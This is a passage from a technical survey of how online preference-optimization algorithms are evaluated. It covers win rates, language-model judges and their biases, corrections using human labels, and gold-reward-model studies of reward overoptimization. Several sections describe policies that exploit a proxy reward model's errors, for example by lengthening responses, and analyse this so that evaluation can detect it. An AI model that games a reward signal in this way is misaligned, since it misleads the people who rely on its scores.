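Chen and colleagues also tested how the choice of sampler affects DPO. In one version of the experiment, both responses in each training pair came from the previous round's policy. In the other version, one response came from that policy and one came from the initial model.

| Source of the second response | Round 2 win rate | Round 2 average reward | Round 3 win rate | Round 3 average reward |
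|---|---|---|---|---|
| Previous round's policy | 86.95 | −3.35 | 91.24 | −0.02 |
| Initial model | 86.83 | −4.09 | 89.44 | −2.63 |

In round 2, the win rates differ by 0.1 points and the average rewards by 0.74 units. In round 3, the differences are 1.8 points and 2.61 units. Chen and colleagues explain that responses from the initial model lose so consistently that the labels provide little information about how to improve further. Once the policy learns to beat the initial model, its progress slows.

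The paper prints the two round 3 rewards in the opposite order, probably by mistake, with −2.63 for the previous round's policy and −0.02 for the initial model. Its main table gives −0.02 for DPO with both responses from the current policy, and its discussion describes a larger change in reward under that sampler. If the printed order were correct, the policy with the higher win rate would have the lower average reward, and the experiment would be an example of reversal.

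The opponent is also uncertain. The text says it is the initial model, but nearly identical scores appear in the main table for the AlpacaEval prompts, where the initial model has a win rate of 29.46 percent. A model should score 50 percent against itself, so the opponent may have been another, stronger model. The two scores diverge in either case, though the comparison covers only one base model and one reward model. Scoring the stated opponent against itself is an easy way to catch such a mix-up.

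### Counting wins and averaging probabilities

When people judge the responses, each label is partly random, and the share of wins approaches the average win probability as labels accumulate. With a reward model as the judge, the experimenter can either count a win whenever the policy's response has the higher score, or apply σ to the difference in scores and average the resulting probabilities. Chen and colleagues do not specify which method they used for their win rates.

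Counting wins ignores their margins. Policy A, which is 1 unit ahead on both prompts, has a win rate of 100 percent if wins are counted and 73 percent if win probabilities are averaged. A policy only 0.1 units ahead on both prompts also gets 100 percent by counting, but 52 percent by averaging. Counting lowers policy B's win rate from 68 percent to 50, which makes the reversal larger. The lower limit on reward regret doesn't apply to counted wins, because a change of 0.1 units can turn every loss into a win.

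Counting wins seems to only partly solve the problem of the unknown optimum. The best policy wins on every prompt where the opponent's response is not already the best, so its win rate is close to 100 percent, and the preference regret of any other policy is the share of comparisons it fails to win. Sriraman and Block's definition of win rate has this form. But the regret reaches zero as soon as a policy is slightly better than the opponent on every prompt, however much better the best responses are.

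Averaged probabilities have a different weakness in that they depend on the scale of the scores. If a reward model's scores all double, a lead of 1 unit becomes 2 and the win probability rises from 73 to 88 percent, while counted wins stay the same. Averages are therefore meaningful only if score differences match the log-odds of real preferences. Saving the raw scores lets an experimenter report both versions without rescoring the responses.

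### When preferences form a cycle

The link between win rate and reward regret assumes that preferences come from a reward. *Iterative Nash Policy Optimization* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2024) drops that assumption, citing psychological evidence that one person's choices can form a cycle. A group's preferences can also form a cycle, even if every member is consistent. Suppose a third of labellers rank three policies' responses A, B, C, another third rank them B, C, A, and the rest rank them C, A, B. Then two thirds prefer A to B, two thirds prefer B to C, and two thirds prefer C to A.

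| Policy | Win rate against A | Against B | Against C | Lowest win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 50% | 67% | 33% | 33% |
| B | 33% | 50% | 67% | 33% |
| C | 67% | 33% | 50% | 33% |
| Equal mixture of the three | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% |

When B is the fixed opponent, A looks best with a win rate of 67 percent, and the mixture wins only 50 percent. But no opponent beats the mixture more than half the time, while A loses two thirds of its comparisons with C, which its win rate against B doesn't show. Under the Bradley–Terry model, by contrast, a response that beats B by a wide margin also beats everything worse than B.

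Zhang, Yu and colleagues use the same kind of two-policy game as Wang and colleagues, with τ as the weight of the KL penalties:

J(π₁, π₂) = P(π₁ beats π₂) − τ · KL(π₁, π_ref) + τ · KL(π₂, π_ref)

The game's equilibrium, the Nash policy, wins at least half its comparisons with any opponent when the penalties are negligible. The duality gap measures how far a policy π is from it:

Duality gap(π) = max over π₁ of J(π₁, π) − min over π₂ of J(π, π₂)

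The first term is the value that π's strongest opponent achieves against π, and the second is the value that π achieves against that opponent. Without penalties, A's gap is 0.67 − 0.33 ≈ 0.33, and the mixture's is zero. J(π₁, π₂) and J(π₂, π₁) always add up to 1, so the gap is twice the amount by which π's value against its strongest opponent falls short of 1/2. This makes the gap twice the game-based regret that Wang and colleagues use.

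INPO, the algorithm in *Iterative Nash Policy Optimization*, updates the policy on comparisons between its own responses and keeps it close to both its previous version and the reference policy. The paper proves that the gap of a mixture of the policies from all T rounds shrinks like 1/√T, and that the final policy converges to the Nash policy if the penalty for moving away from the previous policy grows steadily from round to round. Both results assume exact knowledge of how likely each response is to beat the current policy. The practical version avoids estimating those win rates. It generates eight responses per prompt and picks a best and a worst through a tournament of 11 comparisons, instead of comparing all 28 pairs.

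The experiments report benchmark scores instead of the duality gap. All three algorithms below started from the same 8-billion-parameter model and used the same training oracle, a preference model that compares two responses directly.

| Algorithm | AlpacaEval 2.0 | Arena-Hard | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Iterative DPO | 28.5 | 29.6 | 8.29 |
| SPPO | 32.8 | 29.2 | 8.26 |
| INPO | 42.6 | 37.8 | 8.43 |

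Arena-Hard, like AlpacaEval 2.0, reports a win rate against the saved responses of one GPT-4 model. INPO leads on all three benchmarks, but none of these scores involves a search for the opponent that would do best against it. SPPO is 4.3 points ahead of DPO on AlpacaEval 2.0 and 0.4 points behind on Arena-Hard. This reversal is weak evidence of a cycle because the second gap is small and the two benchmarks use different prompts.

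INPO scored 37.6 on AlpacaEval 2.0 when a Bradley–Terry reward model supplied the labels, 5 points lower than with the preference model. Zhang, Yu and colleagues take this as support for modelling preferences without a reward. But the preference model may have been the more accurate labeller, which would raise the score even if preferences contained no cycles.

Computing the exact duality gap requires a search over all policies, but any single opponent gives a lower bound. If the KL terms are negligible and some opponent beats the policy 60 percent of the time, the gap is at least 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2. An experimenter can therefore test the policy against earlier checkpoints and rival algorithms and report its lowest win rate. A stricter test is to freeze the policy and train a new one to beat it. If the new policy fails to do so, the gap may still be large, because the training method could be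 at fault.

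## Checking the language model that judges the responses

A win rate measures preference regret only if the judge chooses as people would, and a language-model judge often doesn't. Some of its errors shrink the measured differences between policies, while others favour one policy and can rank two policies in the wrong order. Human labels on a small sample of comparisons help an experimenter detect both kinds of error and correct the win rate.

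### Fixing the procedure

*The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026) treats a verdict as a random draw that depends on the prompt, the two responses, the judge's instructions, and settings such as the judge model, its temperature and the order of the responses. An experimenter therefore has to use the same procedure for every policy:

1. Write one prompt template that tells the judge what counts as better and how to state its verdict.
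2. Use a dated version of the judge, because a provider can change the model behind an undated name.
3. Fix the judge's temperature, for example at 0, which amounts to greedy decoding.
4. Show every pair twice, once with the policy's response first and once with it second.
5. Average the scores from the two orders, so that a win in one order and a loss in the other count as a tie.

A judge can give different verdicts on the same responses even when its version is fixed. *Pinned and Still Unstable* (2026) ran two judges, Gemini 2.5 Pro and a dated version of Claude Haiku 4.5, ten times on each of 80 prompts from Arena-Hard. One judge gave the same verdict all ten times on 76 to 82 percent of the prompts, depending on the order of the responses, and the other did so on 92.5 percent. Averaging repeated verdicts reduces this noise. If the provider withdraws the judge, an experimenter who has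 saved every response can judge all the policies again with another model.

### How random error shrinks a gap

Let W be a policy's win rate in human labels, and suppose the judge matches the human label with probability q, whichever response people prefer. The judge records a win for the policy in two cases. Either people prefer the policy's response and the judge agrees, which has probability qW, or people prefer the opponent's and the judge gets it wrong, which has probability (1 − q)(1 − W). The sum is

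Observed win rate = qW + (1 − q)(1 − W) = (1 − q) + (2q − 1)W

If the judge labels each comparison correctly with probability q = 0.8, a true win rate of 70 percent is measured as 62 percent, and one of 60 percent as 56 percent. The order stays the same because the measured win rate rises with the true one whenever q is above one half. But the gap shrinks by 40 percent, from 10 points to 6, as does the measured difference in preference regret. Detecting the smaller gap takes almost three times as many comparisons.

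A judge may also recognize wins better than losses. Its sensitivity, q₁, is the probability that it picks the policy's response when people prefer that response. Its specificity, q₀, is the probability that it picks the opponent's response when people prefer the opponent's. The formula becomes

Observed win rate = (1 − q₀) + (q₀ + q₁ − 1)W

*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a judge with a sensitivity (q₁) of 0.9 and a specificity (q₀) of 0.7. With this judge, the observed win rate is too high when the true rate is below 75 percent and too low when it is above. The difference between two observed rates is the true difference multiplied by q₀ + q₁ − 1, which statisticians call Youden's J and which is 0.6 in this example. If J is 0, the observed rate is the same whatever people prefer.

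### How policy-dependent error reverses an order

The judge's ranking of two policies is reliable only if q₀ and q₁ are the same for both. Suppose people prefer policy A's responses to the opponent's 70 percent of the time and policy B's 65 percent, but B writes longer answers and the judge favours length. The judge recognizes 80 percent of A's wins and 80 percent of its losses (sensitivity and specificity of 0.8), but 90 percent of B's wins and only 65 percent of its losses. The measured win rates are then 62 percent for A and 71 percent for B, which puts the worse policy 9 points ahead.

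*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) reports such a reversal with judges that graded single answers as right or wrong. On biology questions from the MMLU-Pro benchmark, Gemma 3 12B was 4.8 points more accurate than Qwen 2.5 7B, but Mistral Large, as judge, scored it 12.7 points lower. Mistral Large's J was 0.38 on Qwen's answers and only 0.09 on Gemma's. A second judge, Gemma 4 31B, also scored Gemma 3 lower than Qwen, by 11.5 points, although both it and Gemma 3 are Gemma models.

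A judge's accuracy in pairwise comparisons can also depend on the opponent. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2026) compared two judges' verdicts with human votes from Chatbot Arena, a site where users choose between the answers of two anonymous models. In the comparisons it used, one of the two models was always Claude Opus 4.

| Opponent of Claude Opus 4 | J of GPT-4o-mini | J of GPT-5.2 |
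|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.43 | 0.14 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.31 | 0.46 |
| Qwen3-235B | 0.14 | 0.14 |

Each figure comes from fewer than 50 votes, so part of the variation is chance. Even at the highest value, the judge would measure less than half of a true gap.

### Position

Some judges tend to pick the first response, and others the second. Recent measurements disagree about how much of this position bias remains. *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?* (2026) found almost no position bias in five language-model judges from 2026. *LLMAdBench* (2026), which compares responses that contain advertising, found that swapping the order of the responses led to inconsistent verdicts in 31 percent of cases on average across eight judges, and in 24 percent for the most stable judge.

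On the same task, judges can also differ greatly in how often the order of the responses changes their verdict. On SummEval summaries, *BayesJudge* (2026) found 908 samples where Claude Haiku 4.5's verdict depended on the order. The judge chose whichever response came second in 794 of them, and whichever came first in only one. DeepSeek-V4-Flash had 142 such samples, choosing the second response in 68 and the first in 38. Experimenters should therefore measure the reversal rate on their own comparisons.

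When the two responses are swapped, independent random error can reverse a judge's verdict at most 50 percent of the time. If the judge picks the policy's response with the same probability p in either order, the two verdicts differ with probability 2p(1 − p), which is at most 1/2. *Who Judges Matters* (Awuni, Achenie and colleagues, 2026) found reversals in 55.4 percent of pairs across judges from four families of open-weight models, and in 78.8 percent for Gemma 2, so the order must have influenced those verdicts.

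Averaging the verdicts from the two orders removes the advantage of a position, but it turns every pair whose verdict reverses into a tie, even if one response is clearly better. If 30 percent of pairs reverse and the policy wins 70 percent of the rest, its measured win rate is 64 percent. This shrinks the measured gap between policies, much as random error does.

### Length and style

Swapping the order of the answers doesn't correct for a judge's preference for long ones, because the same answer is longer in both orders. *Judging the Judges* (2026) separated length from content by testing judges on answers with added filler and on answers cut short. Llama and two other judges favoured the padded answers, with scores of 0.24 to 0.44 on a scale where 0 means no preference. Claude leaned towards the shorter ones, at −0.12, and GPT-4o was nearly neutral. All the judges chose the complete answer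 over the truncated one at least 88 percent of the time, so a judge can prefer complete answers without favouring padding.

More capable judges are less sensitive to padding. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026) measured a verbosity bias of 0.55 for the small model Qwen3-1.7B and about 0.13 for judges from MiniMax. But *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?* found verbosity bias in all five of its 2026 judges, which had almost no position bias. When win rates lack a length correction like AlpacaEval 2.0's, reporting each policy's average response length lets readers see whether this bias could explain a lead.

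Emotional tone and appeals to authority also changed those judges' verdicts. When the tone changed, the prompt accounted for 90 percent of the variation in flipped verdicts, so some rewrites flipped nearly every judge's verdict and others almost none. Adding judges to a panel does little to correct such shared errors. If three judges are each right 80 percent of the time and err independently, a majority vote is right 90 percent of the time. With a correlation of 0.5 between their errors, the formula in *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* gives only 82 percent.

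### The judge's own family

A Qwen judge that often picks Qwen's responses may be biased, or Qwen's responses may be better. Awuni and colleagues separated the two explanations by holding the responses fixed and changing the judge. They used a large and a small model from each of four families (Llama 3.1, Qwen 2.5, Gemma 2 and Yi 1.5). Each family judged all six pairings of families on 194 prompts in both orders, giving 9,312 verdicts. No model judged its own responses.

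Each family's responses received 3.4 to 8.4 points more support from their own family's judge than from the other three. Comparing a judge's support for its own family with its support for the others gives a bias of 16 points for Qwen and none for Yi, because Qwen's responses were the strongest and Yi's the weakest. Correcting for this gives 7.6 points for both. Familiarity may explain part of the bias. A judge assigned about twice the probability per token to its own family's responses, and controlling for this reduced the bias by 61 percent.

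In a test with medical questions, *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026) found that hiding the models' names removed only about 8 percent of judges' preference for their own answers, so it is not an adequate remedy. Not every judge has this preference. *Play Favorites* (2025), which controlled for answer quality, found it in GPT models and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, hardly any of it in two weaker Claude models, and the opposite in Llama 3 8B.

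Experiments in online preference optimization usually train all their policies from one base model, so a judge's bias toward that model's family should affect the policies about equally. A biased comparison is more likely if a model from the judge's family labelled the training pairs for only one of the algorithms. The policy trained on those labels may have learned to produce the kinds of responses the judge favours, in which case a higher win rate would not show that people prefer them.

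### When GPT-4o-mini replaced the reward model

Changing the oracle that labels the training data is different from changing the judge. Liu and colleagues tried two oracles in their runs on the 1-billion-parameter model. When the reward model supplied the labels, both rival exploration methods did better than passive online DPO. APL learned from far fewer labels, and XPO finished slightly ahead. When GPT-4o-mini supplied the labels, APL lost its early lead, while XPO again finished ahead of passive DPO once its training had stabilized. SEA did best with both oracles.

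The rerun shows that the ranking of exploration methods can depend on which model labels the training pairs. The ranking may have changed because GPT-4o-mini's labels, unlike the reward model's, can be random. Chance could also account for some of the change, since each method had three runs and the curves were noisier than before.

The rerun trained new policies on the new labels, so it does not show that two judges would rank the same policies differently. Liu and colleagues do not say whether the reward model that judged their other runs also judged these policies. If GPT-4o-mini did both the labeling and the judging, the training and the measurement changed together. A test of the judge alone would have both models judge the same saved responses from one set of trained policies.

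### Correcting a win rate with human labels

Suppose a judge has compared a policy with its opponent on 2,000 prompts, and people have labelled a random 200 of the same comparisons.

| | Judge picks policy | Judge picks opponent | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| People prefer policy | 119 | 21 | 140 |
| People prefer opponent | 15 | 45 | 60 |

On the remaining 1,800 prompts, the judge picks the policy 64 percent of the time. The Rogan–Gladen correction, which dates from a 1978 paper on medical screening tests, solves the formula for the observed win rate for W:

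W = (observed win rate + q₀ − 1) / (q₀ + q₁ − 1)

In the labelled sample, the judge has a sensitivity of 119/140 = 0.85 and a specificity of 45/60 = 0.75. The corrected win rate is (0.64 + 0.75 − 1) / (0.85 + 0.75 − 1) = 0.65, or 65 percent.

Prediction-powered inference (PPI) corrects the judge's average without estimating error rates:

W = judge's rate on unlabelled prompts + (human rate − judge's rate on labelled prompts)

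In the labelled sample, people pick the policy 70 percent of the time and the judge picks it 67 percent of the time, so PPI adds 3 points and gives 67 percent. A refinement called PPI++ starts from the human rate and gives the judge a weight λ:

W = human rate + λ · (judge's rate on unlabelled prompts − judge's rate on labelled prompts)

Setting λ = 1 gives PPI, and setting λ = 0 leaves out the judge. Here the estimate is most precise at a λ of about 0.51, which gives 68.5 percent.

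| Estimate | Win rate | 95 percent interval |
|---|---|---|
| Judge alone | 64.0 | ± 2.2 |
| Human labels alone | 70.0 | ± 6.4 |
| Rogan–Gladen | 65.0 | ± 9.8 |
| PPI | 67.0 | ± 6.3 |
| PPI++ | 68.5 | ± 5.3 |

The judge's own interval is the narrowest, but it measures the judge's preferences and doesn't account for its errors. PPI++ is the most precise of the other four. The 1,800 extra verdicts improve its precision about as much as 90 more human labels would.

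Lee and colleagues tested the Rogan–Gladen correction on Chatbot Arena votes for six models, with GPT-4.1-mini as the judge and a tenth of the votes as the labelled sample. The correction reduced the bias for all six models, and the 95 percent intervals contained the true win rate in 95 to 99 percent of trials.

### When the corrections fail

Rogan–Gladen divides by J, so its estimates are very imprecise when the judge is weak. In Chen, Lu and colleagues' test, with 41 to 49 labels per pair of models, its 90 percent intervals were 76 to 96 points wide, compared with 27 to 30 for PPI++. The same number of human labels alone would give intervals about 23 to 26 points wide, so these judges apparently added no precision.

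Lee and colleagues derive how accurate a judge must be before the Rogan–Gladen correction beats using all the labels for direct human evaluation. For a policy with a true win rate of 50 percent and a judge with equal sensitivity and specificity, the judge must match people about 85 percent of the time, even with unlimited verdicts from the judge. None of the seven judges tested on Chatbot Arena met the accuracy condition the researchers derived, though GPT-4.1-mini did on AlpacaEval.

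Error rates estimated on one policy's responses can also be wrong for another's. In the earlier example, adjusting policy B's win rate with A's error rates would raise it from 71 to 85 percent. B would then lead A by 15 points, although people prefer its responses 5 points less often. In Fiedler's biology comparison, Gemma was truly ahead, but shared error rates moved it from 12.7 points behind to 33 points behind. With separate labels for each model, PPI++ put Gemma ahead by 14.9 points, three times its true lead.

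PPI needs the labelled comparisons to be representative of the rest. Suppose a judge with q = 0.8 gives an observed win rate of 62 percent, and the experimenter deliberately labels equal numbers of human wins and losses. People and the judge each pick the policy in half of the labelled pairs, so PPI's correction is zero and its estimate stays at 62 percent. Rogan–Gladen gives the correct 70 percent, because the balance of wins and losses doesn't change the judge's error rates. Lee and colleagues prefer Rogan–Gladen for this reason.

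The labels from online training are unsuitable for prediction-powered inference (PPI) because the algorithm chose which pairs to label, often based on earlier labels. *Prediction-Powered LLM Ranking with Adaptively Collected Human Feedback* (2026) points out that most PPI methods for evaluation assume the choice of comparisons does not depend on earlier preferences, and it develops a method for ranking models when the choice does depend on them.

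Fiedler recommends reporting sensitivity, specificity and J for each policy, the difference in J between policies, and whether the policies share a labelled sample. If J is low or differs clearly between policies, the experimenter should weaken the claim. A comparison can still be wrong when these values look good. On mathematics questions, Fiedler found no clear difference in J between the two models, yet using shared error rates turned Gemma's true lead of 0.3 points into a deficit of 8.9 points.

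### Whose preferences the labels represent

These corrections treat human labels as the truth, but people disagree. Two researchers in Awuni and colleagues' study labelled 400 pairs as a win for one response or a tie, and agreed on 66.5 percent. Such disagreement limits how well any judge can match a single person. If 80 percent of people prefer the same response in every pair, two people picked at random agree 68 percent of the time. A judge that always picks the majority's choice matches a random person 80 percent of the time, which is the highest rate any judge can reach.

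The Rogan–Gladen correction can also fail when people disagree with each other. Suppose 73 percent of people prefer the policy's response on every prompt, and the judge always picks it, so the observed win rate is 100 percent. The judge's sensitivity is 1 because it agrees with everyone who prefers the policy, and its specificity is 0 because it disagrees with everyone who prefers the opponent. The formula then divides by zero. PPI subtracts the 27-point gap between the judge and people in the labelled sample, which gives the correct 73 percent.

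Lee and colleagues assume that people agree or that a fixed rule settles their disagreements. A majority vote among many labellers is one such rule, but it changes the quantity being estimated. In the example, the policy wins every majority vote, so its human win rate rises from 73 to 100 percent.

Some disagreement comes from mistakes. *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (2026) shows that if the labels contain errors, the judge's estimated sensitivity and specificity measure its agreement with the annotators, not with the truth. It gives a correction that works when the human error rates are known and the judge and annotators err independently. With preferences, however, a minority label may be a mistake or reflect a different taste, and one cannot tell which from the label alone.

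The true win rate depends on who compares the responses. If a policy wins 70 percent of comparisons among paid annotators and 45 percent among a product's users, both rates are correct, and a judge calibrated on the annotators will overstate the policy's win rate among users. Papers should report who labelled the pairs, how many people labelled each pair, and how ties and disagreements were handled.

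## Scoring policies with a gold reward model

An experiment can avoid the cost of human labels, and the question of whose preferences they represent, by treating one reward model as the true reward. The procedure has four steps:

1. Choose a gold reward model, usually a large one trained on human comparisons.
2. Draw pairs of responses from the policy and label each pair with the gold model's scores.
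3. Train on the labels, either by fitting a smaller proxy reward model and maximizing its score, or with a method such as DPO that needs no separate proxy.
4. Generate the trained policy's responses to held-out prompts and average their gold scores.

In this synthetic setting the gold score is the true reward, so if one policy's average gold score is 0.2 higher than another's, its reward regret is exactly 0.2 lower. These averages are over all prompts and responses, and experiments estimate them from a finite test set. Unlike a win rate, the average gold score doesn't level off when a policy becomes much better than its opponent.

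### The original experiment and its curves

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) introduced this set-up in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* to find out how far one can train a policy on a proxy before the policy gets worse. Human labels would have cost too much, because the curves require many measurements of small effects. Their gold model had 6 billion parameters, and their proxies had between 3 million and 3 billion. The gold model labelled 100,000 pairs, and they kept a tenth of these to test the proxies.

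They optimized the policy against each proxy in two ways, by best-of-N sampling and by reinforcement learning, and tracked the gold score as the policy moved away from its starting point. With d as the square root of the KL divergence from the initial policy, and the initial policy's score set to 0, the following curves fitted the gold scores:

Best-of-N: R(d) = d(α − βd)

Reinforcement learning: R(d) = d(α − β log d)

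In both formulas, α sets how fast the gold score rises at first, and β sets how strongly further optimization lowers it. Both coefficients depend on the proxy and differ between the two methods. This β is unrelated to the KL penalty that has the same symbol elsewhere.

The best-of-N curve peaks at d = α/(2β), where the gold score is α²/(4β). If α = 1 and β = 0.25, the peak is at d = 2, a KL divergence of 4. For best-of-N the divergence is log N − (N − 1)/N, so the peak comes at N ≈ 147. Choosing among more responses raises the proxy score further but increases reward regret, and at d = 4 the policy is no better than at the start. The reinforcement learning curve peaks at d = exp(α/β − 1).

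Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-N formula from data up to N = 1,000, then tested it at N = 60,000, so its fit there was a true prediction. They caution that the reinforcement learning formula probably fails near d = 0, where its slope is infinite.

Two kinds of proxy error explain the two coefficients. If the proxy score is the gold score plus independent noise, selecting responses with high proxy scores partly selects for high noise. When both are normally distributed and the noise has a third of the gold score's variance, the gold score rises on average by three quarters of any gain in proxy score. Such noise lowers α by making the gold score rise more slowly than the proxy score, but it can't make the gold score fall. Gao and colleagues attribute the fall, and so most of β, to responses unlike those in the proxy's training data. If longer answers were better in that data, for example,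 the proxy might continue to reward length after it stops helping. In their runs, β shrank steadily as the proxy model got larger.

Several of their other findings affect how to run a gold-model experiment:

- With fewer than about 2,000 labelled pairs, proxies of every size were little better than chance.
- A policy with 6 billion parameters gained less than one with 1.2 billion, but both peaked at almost the same KL divergence.
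- Reinforcement learning used far more KL divergence than best-of-N for the same improvement, so equal divergence doesn't mean equal optimization when the methods differ.
- A KL penalty had the same effect on the gold score as stopping early, although this may depend on the training settings.

Researchers can plot gold score against training steps to find where the score peaks, but a developer without a gold model cannot. Reporting each algorithm's highest gold score therefore overstates how well the algorithm would perform in use, unless the developer can find the peak another way, such as by having people compare saved policies.

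### Retraining the reward model in rounds

Overoptimization begins when the policy produces responses that the proxy cannot score reliably. In *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization*, Dai, Chen and colleagues (2025) divided the responses generated during training into those made only of tokens that were plausible under the proxy's training data and those with at least one implausible token. In three runs, the proxy agreed with the gold model on 72 to 76 percent of comparisons involving fully plausible responses, but on only 58 to 62 percent of those involving responses with an implausible token. Responses with implausible tokens became more common as training continued.

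More labels on the initial policy's responses may not solve this problem. *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama, 2025) shows that if the proxy cannot represent the true reward exactly, unlimited data from the initial policy gives the best fit for that policy's responses. This fit generally differs from the best fit for the current policy's responses. Training in rounds addresses the mismatch by collecting labels on the current policy's responses.

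Gao and colleagues use their formula to predict the benefit. Suppose k rounds each cover a distance of d/k, the distances add up, and the coefficients stay the same. The total gold score is then

k · (d/k) · (α − β log(d/k)) = d(α − β log d) + βd log k

The last term is the gain from splitting training into rounds. Going from one round to two adds as much as going from two to four, so each extra round helps less. The gain doesn't involve α, because new labels of the same quality are as noisy as the old ones. Gao and colleagues did not test this prediction.

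Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, ran four rounds of RLHF with a 7-billion-parameter gold model, proxies of 70 and 160 million parameters, and a 410-million-parameter policy. In each round, they added gold labels for 1,000 prompts, trained a new proxy and optimized the policy against it. They repeated most variants eight times. The gap between proxy and gold scores narrowed from round to round, but the gains faded after about three rounds and some overoptimization remained after the fourth. This matches the prediction that returns diminish but doesn't test the formula, because each round was a full training run rather than a share of a fixed distance.

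The benefit depended on what each round carried over from earlier ones. Training the proxy on the labels from all rounds gave the highest gold scores, particularly at KL divergences of 50 to 200. That proxy also had four times as many labels by the last round, so the amount of data could explain its advantage. But fresh labels helped even when their number stayed the same, since a proxy trained on only the newest 1,000 prompts did much better than the first-round proxy. Beyond a divergence of about 200, policies trained on the first-round proxy fell to negative gold scores, while those in the fourth round stayed positive.

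Restarting the policy from the initial model in every round was the most reliable choice. When the policy continued from the previous round, it overoptimized again in the second round, and its average gold score stayed at or below zero in the third and fourth. Wolf and colleagues attribute this to a loss of variety in the policy's responses, which leaves later training little to learn from. Starting partway between the previous round's starting point and its final policy gave steady improvement, but the runs that had overoptimized most didn't recover. These results are relevant to implementing SE-POPO. As Chen and colleagues describe it, the algorithm restarts from the reference policy at every stage and uses the improved policy only as the sampler.

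The average gold score can also miss differences between the distributions of proxy and gold scores. Wolf and colleagues compared the full distributions and found that they moved apart again at high KL divergence in every round. Experimenters can check for this if they save each response's scores.

Ackermann and colleagues retrain the proxy without new labels. They weight each old comparison by the current policy's probability of producing both responses, divided by the initial policy's. If the current policy is three times as likely to write each response, the comparison gets a weight of nine. The method makes estimates noisier, because a few comparisons can dominate, but it outperformed standard RLHF on summarization and chatbot tasks. It would be a useful baseline for online algorithms, since their lead over it would show what the new labels add beyond retraining.

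### Choices that affect the result

Published set-ups differ widely in scale:

| Study | Gold model | Proxies | Policy | Labelled data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gao and colleagues | 6 billion | 3 million to 3 billion | 1.2 or 6 billion | 100,000 pairs |
| Wolf and colleagues | 7 billion | 70 or 160 million | 410 million | 1,000 prompts per round |
| Dai and colleagues | 8 billion | 774 million to 2.7 billion | 7 billion | 30,000 pairs |

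**Size of the gold model.** The gold model is larger than the proxy in all three studies. Ackermann and colleagues explain that human judgement is like a very large reward model, which even a large proxy can only approximate. Pairing a large gold model with a small proxy, they say, reproduces this approximation problem at lower cost. A proxy that could copy the gold model exactly would make overoptimization look easier to avoid than it is. Nobody knows which size ratio matches the real gap between people and a proxy, so an experiment with several proxy sizes is more informative than an experiment with one.

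Gao and colleagues labeled the response with the higher gold score as the winner. They also tried sampling labels from the gold model's win probabilities, but the results were noisier. Deterministic labels make learning easier than human labels would. If two responses' gold scores differ by 0.1, one deterministic label is enough to identify the better one, whereas under the Bradley–Terry model it takes about 1,100 sampled labels for the majority to be right 95 percent of the time. An algorithm may therefore need far more labels from people than it needed in a deterministic experiment.

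Deterministic labels also omit how much higher the winning response scored. Suppose policy A scores 1 on each of two prompts, while policy B scores 0 on one and 3 on the other. B has the higher average, 1.5 against 1. Taking the square root of every score leaves all deterministic labels unchanged but lowers B's average to 0.87, below A's. The learner therefore cannot determine from these labels alone which policy has lower regret. Sampled labels make this possible, because a response wins more often when its score lead is larger.

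**Shared base models.** In *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation*, Wen, Lou and colleagues (2024) trained ten reward models from the same 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model, varying only how many training labels they flipped, and used each as the gold model for the other nine. This design isolates the effect of label errors, but models with the same base may share weaknesses unrelated to those errors. A gold model that shares a proxy's weakness will give high scores to responses that exploit it, so the experiment will show less overoptimization than human judges would see. Dai and colleagues reduced this risk by training the gold model from Llama 3 and the proxies from other, smaller models, including GPT-2.

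Gao and colleagues normalized each reward model's scores by shifting them so that the initial policy averaged 0, and also scaled the gold scores to a variance of 1. The shift makes curves easier to compare without changing the differences between policies. The scaling changes the units of those differences, so if the raw gold scores have a standard deviation of 4, a raw difference of 0.3 becomes 0.075. Experimenters should state which units they use and apply the same shift and scale to all policies and rounds. Centring each round's scores on that round's policy would give every policy an average of 0 and hide any improvement.

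Deterministic labels also train the proxy to be certain about every pair, which makes its score differences too large to read as log-odds. Gao and colleagues corrected this after training by rescaling the proxy's scores to fit the gold model's win probabilities on a validation set.

### Whether the training oracle should also be the scorer

In the set-up above, which Chen and colleagues use, the gold model both labels the training pairs and scores the final policy. After three rounds, the average rewards on held-out prompts were −2.33 for DPO, −2.09 for XPO and −2.03 for SE-POPO. If the gold model's scores are the true rewards, SE-POPO has 0.30 units less reward regret than DPO and 0.06 less than XPO.

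The defence of using the same reward model to label the data and score the policies is that a real system has only one oracle. This argument has some merit, because with a different scorer, an algorithm could lose points for learning exactly the preferences in its labels.

But a policy can also learn to exploit the errors of an oracle that is a reward model. In the example below, the oracle overrates some feature of the responses, such as length, and policy B has learned to produce more of it.

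| Policy | True reward | Training oracle's score | Second scorer with half the error | Second scorer without the error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1.0 | 1.2 | 1.1 | 1.0 |
| B | 0.7 | 1.5 | 1.1 | 0.7 |

The oracle ranks B first, although A is better. A second scorer reveals the mistake only if it doesn't share the error. If it shares half the error, it scores A and B equally. Training a second reward model on the same data with a different random seed is a weak check because the two models are likely to share errors. Dai and colleagues combined four proxies that differed only in their seeds and found that the ensembles did not reliably prevent overoptimization. They attribute this to all four proxies overrating the same unfamiliar responses. An independent scorer should have a different base model and different preference data.

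Response length could plausibly cause such an error in Chen and colleagues' results. On the AlpacaEval prompts, the third-round DPO policy's responses were nearly twice as long as the starting model's, and those of XPO and SE-POPO were another 4 percent longer. Chen and colleagues explain that the exploration terms in both algorithms encourage longer responses. If the oracle overrates length, some of the 0.30-unit lead comes from that error, and we cannot tell how much from the oracle's own scores.

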